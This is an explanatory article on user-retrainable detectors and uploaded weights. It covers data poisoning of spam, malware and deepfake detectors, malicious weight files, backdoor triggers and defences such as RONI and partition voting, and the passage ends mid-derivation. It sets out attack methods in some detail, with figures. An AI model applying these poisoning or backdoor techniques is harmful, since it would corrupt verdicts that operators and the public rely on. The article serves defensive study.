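# Letting Users Retrain Detectors and Upload Weights: Data Poisoning, Malicious Files and Reliability

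## How users retrain detectors and upload weights

A detector is a machine-learning model that scores an input and flags it when the score passes a set value. Email providers use detectors to find spam, antivirus companies to find malware, newsrooms to find deepfakes (recordings generated or altered by AI), and factories to find faulty parts. Online services now let people without a machine-learning team make their own. A user uploads example images, and the service trains a detector on them and makes it available for queries at a web address. Many services also let users upload a file containing a detector they trained elsewhere. Others collect samples and corrections from the public, which the operator (the organisation that runs the service) can use to improve a shared detector.

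In each case, a contributor, meaning any user whose data, labels, reports or files enter the service, can change verdicts that other people rely on. Contributors may make these verdicts wrong by mistake or on purpose.

### Scores, thresholds, labels and weights

A detector's raw output is a number, and turning the number into a verdict is a separate step. The first version of DeepFake-O-Meter, a free deepfake-checking website from Siwei Lyu's group at the University at Buffalo, kept the two apart in its code. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepFake-o-meter*, gave outside developers a template with one function that returns a confidence score, the "soft label", and another that turns this score into "real" or "fake", the "hard label". The cut-off between the two verdicts is the threshold. (In that version a low score meant fake. The later version reports the probability that the input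 is fake, so there a high score means fake, and anyone who plugs in a detector has to get the direction right.)

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more fakes but also raises its false positive rate, the share of genuine or harmless inputs it wrongly flags. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) published figures for the detectors of their own company, BitMind, that show how much the threshold matters. On 843,692 face images, most of them fakes, BitMind's image detector scored a random fake higher than a random genuine picture about 95% of the time. Yet at the fixed threshold of 0.5, only 67.8% of its verdicts were right. A threshold that made the false positive rate equal to the share of fakes missed would have put both at 11.5%. Video was harder, and at a threshold that gave a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 24% of the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024,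 a collection of media that circulated in 2024.

A detector calculates its score using many adjustable numbers called weights. BitMind's image detector has 1.11 billion. To train a detector, software runs examples through it, compares each output with the example's label (the answer someone has given as correct), and adjusts the weights slightly so that the two agree better. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so if forged pictures are labelled genuine, training makes the detector more likely to classify them as genuine.

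Retraining means training an existing detector further, or again, on new data. It includes fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights instead of random ones and so usually needs far fewer examples. A weight file stores the resulting weights, often with other content such as class names.

### One job from upload to use

Ultralytics, the company behind a widely used family of object-detection models called YOLO, runs a platform that covers the whole process of retraining detectors and uploading weights. For example, a building firm might want a detector for workers without hard hats.

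A user begins by uploading images, along with label files if they have them. According to Ultralytics' *Datasets*, the platform then checks format and size, shrinks very large images, makes previews, reads the labels and computes statistics. A dataset is ready for training once processing has finished and it contains at least one training image, one validation or test image, and one labelled image. None of these checks tests whether an image labelled "helmet" shows a helmet.

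Users can easily introduce errors by accident at this stage. Label files refer to classes by number, and when a user deletes or merges a class, every higher number moves down to close the gap, so a label file from before the change points to the wrong classes. The platform does not import labels in Pascal VOC, a common older format. It warns the user first, then imports the images without their labels and may assign them a class named after the folder they were in.

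Users label the images next. In Ultralytics, they can draw boxes by hand, use general-purpose models, or have their own earlier detector propose the labels. Using the earlier detector saves a lot of work, but objects it regularly misses can also be missing from the new training labels unless a person notices. Users can also set up an automated workflow, which Ultralytics calls an Agent, to add images to the dataset whenever a detection meets some condition, such as a confidence within a chosen range. These images arrive unlabelled for someone to review. Even so, a passer-by who can put things in front of the camera gains some influence over what the next detector trains on, without having an account.

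Then the firm picks a starting model. According to Ultralytics' *Models*, this can be an official YOLO model, one of the firm's earlier models, or an uploaded .pt file of up to 1 GB, the usual format of the machine-learning library PyTorch. On upload, the platform automatically reads the file's metadata: the task, the architecture, the class names, the input size and, if the file contains them, training results and performance figures. Those figures come from the uploader's file, not from a new test. Reading such a file can also be a security risk, because some weight files can run code when a program opens them. Fine-tuning from an uploaded file or an earlier model produces a new model and leaves the old one unchanged.

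Training a small detector on a rented graphics processor can cost less than six dollars. Ultralytics' *Train vision AI models in clicks, not days* gives a training time of two to three hours for a small model making 100 passes through 1,000 images, on a processor that costs $1.89 an hour. At that price, an attacker could try out twenty variants of a poisoned dataset for less than $120 before submitting one.

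The platform evaluates the new model on images kept out of training. It reports precision (the share of the model's detections that are correct), recall (the share of real objects that the model found), and curves showing how both change with the threshold. It can also rank the images on which the model did worst, which helps find bad labels. But the contributor chose and labelled the images and decided which to use for training and which for testing. If the contributor supplies no validation images, the platform usually moves some over from the training set. The score therefore measures agreement with the contributor's own labels, and if the same mislabelling runs through the whole dataset, a detector that reproduces it scores highly.

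To publish, the firm switches its project from private to public and confirms in a dialog, or it deploys the model at an address that other programs can query. Whoever sends a query can set the confidence threshold, which defaults to 0.25, so the person who trained the detector and studied its error curves may not be the one who chooses the threshold.

Others can now find the model in the public catalogue described in Ultralytics' *Explore Datasets, Models, and Projects*. Anyone can browse the catalogue and try public models there without an account. Account holders can also clone a public model, which copies it and its weights into their own project, or clone a dataset with all its images and labels.

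### Swapping the weights behind a running service

Roboflow, a competing platform, emphasizes hosting weights trained elsewhere. It stores frozen snapshots of a dataset, called versions, and Roboflow's *Upload Custom Model Weights* recommends attaching an uploaded weight file to its corresponding version. The ordinary prediction command for that version then runs on the uploaded weights instead of the earlier model that Roboflow trained, so programs that use the command switch models without any change to their code.

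Honest teams upload weights because they can train a detector wherever they like and keep the same connection. But anyone with upload rights or a stolen access key can also replace a working detector in a single step, without poisoning data or running any training on the platform. A user can upload weights to several projects at once.

Roboflow accepts uploads only from listed model families, some of which must be trained with a particular release of the training software. It no longer accepts new uploads of several older YOLO generations. Since July 2026 users can also upload through an AI assistant. According to Roboflow's *MCP Server* (2026), they will get clear error messages for incompatible architectures, missing files and invalid uploads. These checks establish that a model will run but don't show how it classifies.

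Roboflow recommends attaching uploaded weights to a version if the user wants to use them in Label Assist, its model-assisted labelling tool, or as the starting point for training other models. A bad file can therefore affect labels and later detectors, and deleting the file does not undo those effects.

### A website that collects samples and detectors

Visitors to DeepFake-O-Meter upload an image, video or audio recording, choose one or more detectors, and get back a likelihood from each, but they don't train the detectors. In *DeepFake-O-Meter v2.0*, Hou, Ju and colleagues (2024) described 17 detectors from published research, six for images, six for video and five for audio. Each runs in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs and keeps it separate from other programs on the machine. They list among the platform's features that third parties can create and submit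 containers, and they planned a more convenient way for developers to submit detectors. A developer who submits a container provides the whole program, including the weights.

The upload form also lets users state where a sample came from, label it as genuine or fake (its "ground truth"), and choose whether to share it for academic research. Hou and colleagues wrote that these samples could be used to improve the platform's detectors in the future, but they report no automatic retraining. The system they describe queues a file, runs the chosen detectors on it and returns the scores, so labeling a clip as fake does not change any detector.

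Early use of the site was modest. From 8 February to 9 April 2024 it drew about 19,000 views from 1,975 users, of whom 253 registered and 203 submitted something. They made 4,780 submissions across all detection modules, so a file sent to four detectors probably counts four times. In September of that year, the University at Buffalo's *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024) reported over 6,300 submissions since the previous November. It also reported that in nearly 90% of cases the uploader already suspected a fake. A training set made from such uploads would have too little undisputed genuine material, and many of its labels would be based on hunches. At the time, Lyu's team was training mostly on datasets that it and other research groups had compiled.

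The site is still running. The University at Buffalo's *DeepFake-o-meter* page lists five new detectors in November 2025 and a deepfake check by fact-checkers at the news agency AFP in January 2026. It also warns that the detectors are research prototypes and may give inaccurate or inconsistent results. People outside the research group rely on the site's scores despite this warning. In spring 2026, Lyu called the site the only free open-source platform where ordinary users can test content.

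### How a submission reaches other people

A private detector can still affect outsiders. Suppose a letting agency trains one on its own files to flag forged payslips. Nobody outside the agency can open the model, but it checks every applicant, and an applicant it wrongly flags cannot inspect the labels that led to the error. The agency has no reason to sabotage its own detector, so the likelier attacker is an outsider who gets material into its dataset, for instance by sending doctored applications that the agency later uses as training examples, or by publishing a dataset that the agency copies.

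Users can also copy a public model or dataset, often well beyond what its author can track. Anyone who clones a model can fine-tune it and publish the result for others to build on. Each clone has its own copy of the weights, so if the original author corrects a fault, someone still has to correct it in the clones. People who copy a model or dataset are also poorly placed to judge it, because they have only the performance figures and their own tests on images, and did not see how the data was collected or labeled.

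Submissions travel furthest when an operator builds one common model from everybody's contributions. BitMind does this openly. Miyachi and Uys describe a standing competition in which some outsiders supply AI-generated media and others submit detectors as weight files. Automated checks test whether the media match the request and carry the expected origin data. Suppliers earn more when their media fool the current detectors. The submitted detectors then face public test sets, a private one and fresh media from the competition, and each gets the score

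$$s = \left(M^{1.2} \cdot B^{1.8}\right)^{1/3}$$

where *M* measures how well its verdicts match the truth and *B* how well its stated probabilities do, both scaled so that higher is better. Because the two are multiplied, a detector cannot win on correct verdicts alone if its probabilities are badly off. The winner of each round takes the whole reward and becomes the basis of the detector that BitMind sells access to, after BitMind has fine-tuned and extended it.

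An operator might let users retrain its deepfake detector because detectors become outdated as new generators appear. BitMind tested snapshots of its detector on images from generators that were absent from the oldest snapshot's training data. The AUC (the chance that a random fake outscores a random genuine item) was 0.842 for the oldest snapshot and 0.902 for the newest. On video, it rose from 0.864 to 0.936. BitMind was measuring its own product, but the direction is plausible, and Lyu gives the same reason for wanting samples from the public. A more cautious operator can choose all the training data itself. Fischinger, Hasenbalg and colleagues (2026), in *Media Intelligence Platform*, trained the AI-image detectors of a comparable Austrian website on about 371,000 pictures from existing research collections. This gives visitors no direct way to add malicious data, but it also prevents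 them from directly contributing pictures from the newest generators.

Uploads can also end up in test sets that others use to evaluate their detectors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) includes media that users sent to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service, often because they could not easily tell whether the media were real. This makes the test hard and realistic, but it also gave uploaders some influence over what counts as good performance.

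### What an attacker might want

An attacker's aims come down to five, and each calls for access at a different point.

| Aim | Entry points that serve it |
|---|---|
| Let something through | Training samples and labels; reports that a flagged item was harmless; an altered weight file |
| Raise false alarms | Labels or reports that call genuine material fake or harmful; an altered weight file |
| Make the detector useless | Wrong labels in bulk; poor weights uploaded over a working model |
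| Run code on the operator's or a user's machine | A weight file in a format that allows it; a container |
| Steal data | Code from a weight file or container, on a machine that can reach other people's files |

An attacker who wants to get one thing past a detector, such as their own malware or forged video, needs the detector to keep working on everything else, because one that fails broadly is usually noticed and replaced. They can do this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern is present. False alarms harm different people. If a deepfake detector wrongly flags an authentic recording of a politician taking a bribe, the politician gains a technical-looking excuse. Ruining a detector altogether takes the least skill, but untampered test images would usually reveal it. An attacker can get much the same effect by provoking so many false alarms that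 staff stop reading them.

The number of submissions matters in any attack through samples and labels, and operators can partly limit it. DeepFake-O-Meter v2.0 requires a verified email address and limits a regular account to 30 submissions a day, which slows down one person but does less against a group with many addresses.

An attacker who can run code on the service doesn't need to influence the detector's verdicts. The code can run when the service opens the uploaded file to read its metadata, before any training or evaluation, so testing the detector's accuracy comes too late to prevent the attack. Attackers often go on to steal data. An attacker who uploads a detector in a container may not need to break in, because a detector on a deepfake-checking site receives users' private pictures and recordings as its normal input. The attacker then only has to get them out. Fischinger and colleagues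 run all their services offline, which blocks the obvious method of sending the data over the network.

An attacker who can only submit samples and labels is mostly limited to the first three aims. Uploading a weight file can make all five possible if the service loads the file in a format that can run code, on a machine that holds something worth stealing.

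## Poisoning a shared detector through user reports and samples

Retraining one shared detector on users' samples and corrections helps it keep up with new spam, malware and deepfakes. It also allows data poisoning, in which an attacker submits training data or labels chosen to make the trained model make mistakes.

### The retraining loop

Suppose an operator retrains its detector once a month. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights in month *t*, $D_t$ for the labelled samples already in store, and $S_t$ for the month's submissions. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the detector's score for a sample, $f_\theta(x)$, is from the sample's label *y*. Retraining looks for the weights with the smallest total loss on old and new samples together:

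$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in S_t}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]$$

The submissions then join the store, so $D_{t+1}=D_t\cup S_t$. In this basic form every sample counts the same, no matter who sent it.

The label can come from a user who clicks "not spam", from a paid reviewer, or from other software. According to its research site Securelist, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky trains a spam model on the headers of collected messages and uses its own anti-spam engine's verdicts as the labels. A sender whose email fools the engine can still get a wrong label into the training data, even though no user labels anything.

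If the store starts with 1,000,000 clean samples and receives 50,000 submissions each month, 10% of them from an attacker, the poison rate (the attacker's share of all training samples) is just under 0.5% after the first month. If the operator never deletes anything, it reaches 5% after twenty months and keeps rising towards 10%. Fine-tuning on only the latest submissions takes less compute, but the poison rate is 10% from the start. Keeping old data dilutes an attack, but it also slows the detector's adaptation to new material, and the operator collects submissions to help it adapt.

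The overall poison rate is a poor guide to the damage, though. A flexible detector can treat a small group of similar inputs separately, and then mainly the samples in that group matter. Suppose the training data holds *n* honest samples from the group, labelled genuine, and *k* poisoned ones, labelled fake, and the detector gives them all the same probability *p* of being fake. Under the usual logarithmic loss, they add

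$$-k\log p-n\log(1-p)$$

to the total, which is smallest at $p=k/(n+k)$. So if the store has 40 genuine recordings made on some rare dictaphone, 60 poisoned ones push the score to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector now flags genuine recordings from that device, and the attacker needed only 0.006% of a million samples. Real detectors don't separate groups this neatly, so the count is only a rough guide.

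### Ruining the detector or changing one verdict

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Under Siege*, write the attacker's problem as a second optimisation wrapped around the retraining. The attacker picks the poisoned samples *P* that do most harm after the operator has trained on them:

$$\max_{P}\;L(T,\theta^{*})\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}L(D\cup P,\theta)$$

Here *L* is the total loss on a set of samples, and *T* is the set of inputs on which the attacker wants errors. If *T* covers everything the detector normally sees, the attacker is trying to make it useless. If *T* is one competitor's app or one expected email, the attacker wants that verdict to change and the rest to stay as they were. (A hidden trigger goes further and lets the attacker pick the input later.)

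An exact solution requires the operator's training data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an earlier study of a common type of classifier, assumes that the attacker has this data but calls the assumption generally unrealistic. It suggests that a real attacker could use similar data from elsewhere instead. Attackers can often skip the optimisation.

An operator who notices that poisoning has ruined a detector can restore the old weights. But poisoning that changes only one verdict barely affects average accuracy, so the operator may learn of it only from the victim.

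### Poisoning the SpamBayes filter

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) demonstrated both aims in a well-known paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker can write any email body but can't choose the headers, and the attack emails always enter the training set labelled as spam.

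That label is correct because the attack emails are junk. This is a clean-label attack (one whose poisoned samples carry their true labels), so a reviewer who checks the labels will find nothing to fix. The retrained filter starts to block legitimate mail, or "ham".

SpamBayes gives each word a score based on the emails it has appeared in. If the training set has $N_S$ spam and $N_H$ ham emails, of which $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ contain the word *w*, the raw score is

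$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

This is 0 for a word that has appeared only in ham and 1 for a word that has appeared only in spam. Because a few sightings prove little, SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value *x*:

$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

where *N(w)* is the number of training emails with the word and *s* sets the strength of the pull.

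Take 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, with *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, and suppose that "tender" appears in 20 ham emails and 2 spam emails. Its raw score is 2/22, or 0.09, and its smoothed score is 0.11, so the word counts as good evidence that an email is legitimate. Now an attacker sends 101 junk emails containing it. There are 5,101 spam emails, 103 of them with "tender", and

$$P_S=\frac{103/5101}{103/5101+20/5000}\approx0.83$$

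The smoothed score is also about 0.83, so "tender" has become evidence of spam. The attack has less effect on common words. If "meeting" appears in 1,500 ham and 100 spam emails, the same attack raises its score only from 0.06 to 0.12. The scores of words the attacker leaves out fall very slightly, because the total number of spam emails has grown.

To score a whole message *E*, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, those with scores farthest from 0.5, and pools them with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining separate pieces of statistical evidence:

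$$I(E)=\frac{1+H(E)-S(E)}{2},\qquad H(E)=1-\chi^2_{2n}\!\left(-2\sum_{w}\log f(w)\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of words in the sum, $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, and *S(E)* is *H(E)* with 1 − *f(w)* in place of *f(w)*. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 is ham, one scoring above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is "unsure". If a message's only significant words are ten that behave like "tender", the attack raises its score from below 0.01 to about 0.99.

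In the *dictionary attack*, the attacker doesn't know what mail the victim expects, so they put a whole dictionary into every attack email. Nelson and colleagues tried an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups, which includes slang and common misspellings. They trained the filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the energy company Enron's mail. With 101 attack emails added, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of ham. At that point most people would switch the filter off, which also lets the spam through.

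The attack emails are so long that an attacker who sends 1% of the messages contributes far more than 1% of the words. When the Usenet attack made up 2% of messages, it contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Capping message length, or the number of words one email can contribute, would make this version much harder, but the focused attack doesn't need such long emails.

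In a *focused attack*, the attacker wants the victim to miss one particular email. A firm bidding for a contract could send the customer junk mail containing its competitors' names, products and staff. Nelson and colleagues simulated partial knowledge by letting the attacker guess each word of the target email with a fixed probability. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, the verdict changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets. The 300 attack emails equal 6% of the clean inbox of 5,000 (the paper's figure of 16% is inconsistent with these counts).

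Nelson and colleagues then tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures how each email affects the filter before adding it to the training set. RONI draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random, trains the filter once with the candidate email and once without it, and counts the extra errors. It does this five times and rejects the candidate if the average increase in errors is too large. Adding a dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while adding an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values rejected every dictionary email and none of the 120 ordinary spam emails in the test.

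RONI failed against the focused attack. Those emails harm a message that hasn't arrived yet, so they have little or no effect on the results for the 50 test emails. RONI also needs ten small training runs per candidate, which take little computation for a filter that counts words but would take a great deal for a large neural network with thousands of submissions a day. And since RONI tests one email at a time, an attacker could try to spread the harm over many emails that each stay under the cut-off.

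Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the two thresholds after each retraining, reasoning that the attack raises all scores but mostly preserves their order. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate email as spam, but it classified almost all real spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

### False reports to Gmail

Some of the most advanced spammer groups have regularly tried to poison Gmail's much larger filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam", according to Bursztein (2018) in *Attacks against machine learning*. He reports at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He gives no figure for how much any of them changed the filter's behavior, so his account is good evidence that spammers attempt this but only weak evidence that it works. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a reputation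 system, which makes poisoning one classifier less useful to a spammer.

False complaints can hurt legitimate senders too. Bursztein describes a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. He advises operators never to let reports trigger a penalty directly, but to first judge whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other signals.

### Antivirus companies that copied each other's verdicts

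Antivirus companies receive far more files than their staff can examine, so they share samples and look at each other's verdicts. Many do this through VirusTotal, a Google-owned website that runs an uploaded file through dozens of companies' scanners. If one scanner is wrong and other companies use its verdict as a label, they copy the mistake.

Kaspersky demonstrated this to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes how the company made 20 harmless files, told its own scanner to flag ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal repeatedly. Within ten days, all ten were being flagged by scanners from up to 14 other companies. A German computer magazine had earlier run the same test with a single file, and after some months more than 20 scanners flagged it.

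The copying was less uniform than the number 14 suggests. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), published by the rival company ESET, several of those vendors flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky thought that some of the detections probably came from aggressive general rules. But each of the ten harmless files that Kaspersky had flagged was also flagged by at least one other vendor, which chance doesn't explain well. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kaspersky's analyst and an ESET researcher later agreed that false verdicts do spread between vendors and that multi-scanner services are useful to people who understand their limits.

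An attacker soon exploited the same weakness to cause harm. On 6 March 2013, the attacker sent Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of clean files crafted to contain fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to recognise malware. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malicious. One of the crafted files was an altered printer file that closely resembled the real one, so the software quarantined both. Jia and Batchelder (2013) report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the false detections affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft fixed them within eight hours. Batchelder and Jia (2013) report in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* that Microsoft was receiving thousands of crafted files a month by October.

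This is the best-documented successful attack of its kind, and the victim itself described it. But Jia and Batchelder refer only to "automated systems," which may have produced fixed detection patterns instead of retraining a model's weights. The case therefore supports the claim that poisoned submissions can reach customers, but it is weaker evidence of how easily retraining shifts a modern detector.

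Nobody has publicly established who did it. The Reuters report *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) quoted two anonymous former Kaspersky employees who alleged that the company had for years tricked rivals into flagging harmless files. They said its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he accused of copying. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had itself been a victim in 2012. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that Dr.Web and Kaspersky had both experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted rivals' intelligence. His account is consistent with the public 2010 test but doesn't settle whether there was a secret campaign.

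Other companies' accounts leave little doubt that the attacks themselves took place. The antivirus maker Avast found doctored network drivers in many language versions. A former technology chief of its competitor AVG told Reuters that AVG received waves of bad samples, usually four a year, for about four years. He said they stopped after AVG built special filters and improved its detection engine.

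### Samples that make other scanners supply the false label

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American research organisation MITRE, lists a 2020 incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment). Someone had used a code-mutation tool to turn one file into many variants and had uploaded them to VirusTotal, a shared source of samples, within a short time. The variants had the same compile time and shared between 74% and 98% of their code. An early version of the entry, preserved in *added VirusTotal case-study*, says that most of the files wouldn't run, yet several vendors classified them as that ransomware. It also says that the files poisoned the data used to recognise the family. The case documents bad samples with doubtful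 labels in a shared source, but MITRE's description gives no error rates for a detector trained on them, so the size of the harm is unclear.

Lan and colleagues tested both steps of such an attack, but only the first on a live service. They added a tiny, already known malicious file to harmless Android apps, in a folder that the detectors under study ignore. The apps behaved as before. When the researchers uploaded 160 of them to VirusTotal, an average of 13 out of 62 scanners flagged each one, and no app went unflagged. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps repackaged without the malicious file, and no scanner flagged any. An attacker can therefore get a harmless sample labeled as malware without access to the labels.

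They simulated the second step on about 41,000 apps to avoid polluting public data further. The table gives the false positive rates of three detectors at increasing poison rates, with the threshold set to catch 95% of malware. All three detectors use the same features, such as the permissions an app requests and the network addresses in its code.

| Detector | No poison | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
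| Linear classifier | 1.7% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Neural network | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.9% | 11.1% | 13.9% |

With 1% poison, none of these detectors is close to useless. The paper's stronger claim about 1% poison rests mainly on the neural network at a much stricter threshold, where the share of malware caught fell from 54.9% to 43.3%. Those results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 13.5 points) that the size of the drop is uncertain. The boosted trees withstood poisoning far better than SpamBayes did in 2008, although the two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison.

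The attack on one chosen app needed far fewer samples. Lan and colleagues simulated slightly altered clones of TikTok, all labelled as malware. At a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, five clones (0.015% of the training set) made the linear classifier and the boosted trees flag the real TikTok in every run, and the neural network in 80% of runs. The boosted trees' malware detection rate stayed at about 96.5%. At a threshold with a 0.1% false positive rate, the linear classifier never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 clones, and it took 500 clones to make the boosted trees flag it in every run. A strict threshold can therefore protect a targeted app, but at that setting the linear classifier also missed about 40% of malware.

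### Limits on influence

The simplest defence is to limit each contributor's influence. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples per user or giving each further example less weight. If a user's first report counts fully, the second a half, the third a third and so on, 1,000 reports from that user count about as much as seven and a half full-weight reports. He also recommends comparing the new classifier with the old one and testing it on a trusted dataset before launch.

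Attackers get around caps by using more accounts, and Bursztein notes that black-market forums routinely sell accounts and internet addresses. In the example of 50,000 monthly submissions, with a cap of ten per account, an attacker needs 500 accounts to supply a tenth of the submissions. The cap makes a bulk attack more expensive but doesn't stop someone who needs only five clones of one app.

For detectors that update with each new sample, the operator can sometimes calculate how far an attacker could drag them. Kloft and Laskov derived bounds of this kind in 2010 for a detector that keeps a running centre of normal data and flags anything farther than a distance *r* from it. Each accepted sample moves the centre 1/*n* of the way towards itself. An attacker who wants to get a harmful input accepted keeps sending samples just inside the edge on that side, and each pulls the centre over by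 *r*/*n*. If all the samples came from the attacker, the centre could drift anywhere. Honest samples pull it back. When the attacker supplies a share *ν* of the samples and the centre has already moved a distance *D*, the average next step is

$$\frac{\nu r-(1-\nu)D}{n}$$

which reaches zero at $D=r\,\nu/(1-\nu)$. An attacker with 10% of the samples can shift the centre by only 0.11*r* on average. To sneak in an input that lies 1.5*r* from the honest centre, the attacker needs a shift of 0.5*r* and therefore a third of all samples.

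This bound applies to one very simple detector, and it assumes that the honest data does not change and that the detector keeps accepting it. If the shifted detector begins to reject honest samples, they no longer pull it back, so the operator should pause updates when false positives rise. A deep neural network has no single centre from which to calculate a comparable limit.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, test whether a once-clean data source has since been poisoned, focusing on attacks that plant triggers. They argue that poison can't be effective unless it is statistically related to the clean data, and that a test can detect this relation. Their test runs in reasonable time and makes no assumption about the attacker's computing power. It is mathematically guaranteed only to do better than guessing, but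 on two standard image datasets its error rates were close to those of the best earlier method. Honest submissions to a spam or deepfake detection service also change from month to month, so the operator would still have to tell an attack from a new trend.

### Removing samples that look wrong

Operators can also search the submissions for outliers before training. A common filter compares each sample with its *k* nearest neighbours, the training samples most similar to it, and drops the sample if most of them have a different label. This works well on scattered labelling mistakes but fails against clones, because they sit close together and all have the same false label. With *k* = 3, three clones can be enough to get past the filter, since each has the other two among its three nearest neighbours. If clones surround a correctly labelled copy of the targeted app, the filter treats that copy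 as mislabelled.

Lan and colleagues tested such a filter against 100 TikTok clones, with *k* at 3 and at 11. At the threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the boosted trees still flagged TikTok in every run, and the neural network's rate rose from 70% of runs to 100%. At the stricter threshold, the filter stopped the attack in some tests, but the detectors then caught far less malware. For one detector based on the sequence of API calls (calls to ready-made software functions) in an app's code, the filter cut the attack's success from 100% to zero and the share of malware caught from 55.5% to 9.2%.

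An attacker who knows the filter can also design samples to pass it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang did this in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) by adding the filter's rules as constraints to the attacker's optimisation. Their attacks concentrate the poison in a few tight clusters and work partly because the filter learns what is normal from data that already contains the poison. With 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam detector trained on Enron mail from 3% to 24%, despite a range of common filters. Outlier removal still helps against careless attackers and honest mistakes, but an operator shouldn't rely on it against someone who can find out or guess how it works.

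### Voting over separate parts of the data

One defence gives a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned samples look like. The operator uses a fixed rule to assign each training sample to exactly one of, say, 100 groups, then trains a separate detector on each group and takes the majority verdict. Each poisoned sample can therefore affect only one detector's vote. Levine and Feizi developed this method for neural networks in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020).

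Suppose that 80 of the detectors classify an input as harmless and 20 classify it as harmful. Each sample that an attacker adds goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, 29 added samples flip 29 votes, and "harmless" still wins by 51 to 49. A thirtieth could produce a tie. Adding up to 29 poisoned samples therefore cannot change the verdict, whatever they contain. If the attacker can alter existing samples, the guarantee falls to 14, because altering a sample can move it to another group and change two votes.

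Under such a vote, the five TikTok clones could not have changed the verdict. The 101 dictionary emails and the hundreds of files sent to Microsoft are more than the guarantee covers, although they wouldn't necessarily have succeeded. The guarantee also covers only whether poisoning can change the verdict, so it protects a wrong 80-to-20 verdict as much as a right one.

Accuracy suffers because each detector learns from only 1% of the data. Using more groups lets the system tolerate more poisoned samples but leaves each detector with even less data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures, Levine and Feizi could guarantee half of the test verdicts against only nine added samples. The groups must also stay separate from the start. If the operator fine-tunes all 100 detectors from common weights that earlier submissions helped to train, a single old poisoned sample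 may affect every vote, so the guarantee no longer holds.

An operator with user accounts can make the same vote more resistant to poisoning by assigning whole accounts, rather than individual samples, to groups. All of a user's submissions then land in the same group, so a vote of 80 to 20 survives 29 malicious accounts, however many samples each one sends. An attacker can still exceed that limit by buying more accounts.

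## Hidden triggers planted in the training data

The TikTok clones and the junk mail full of a competitor's product names had to resemble their targets. In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses poisoned samples to make the detector react to a trigger, and can later add that trigger to any input.

### How altered samples become a backdoor

The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, to some training samples that have the label they want the trigger to produce. The operator then trains the detector as usual. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the method for deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment in which researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training images.

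A simplified deepfake detector shows why this works. Suppose it calculates the probability that a face is fake as

$$P(x)=\sigma\big(s(x)+v\,t(x)\big)$$

Here *s(x)* sums up the ordinary evidence of forgery, *t(x)* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, *v* is the weight given to the trigger, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When training reaches a sample with label *y* (1 for fake, 0 for genuine), the usual logarithmic loss changes *v* by

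$$\Delta v=-\eta\,\big(P(x)-y\big)\,t(x)$$

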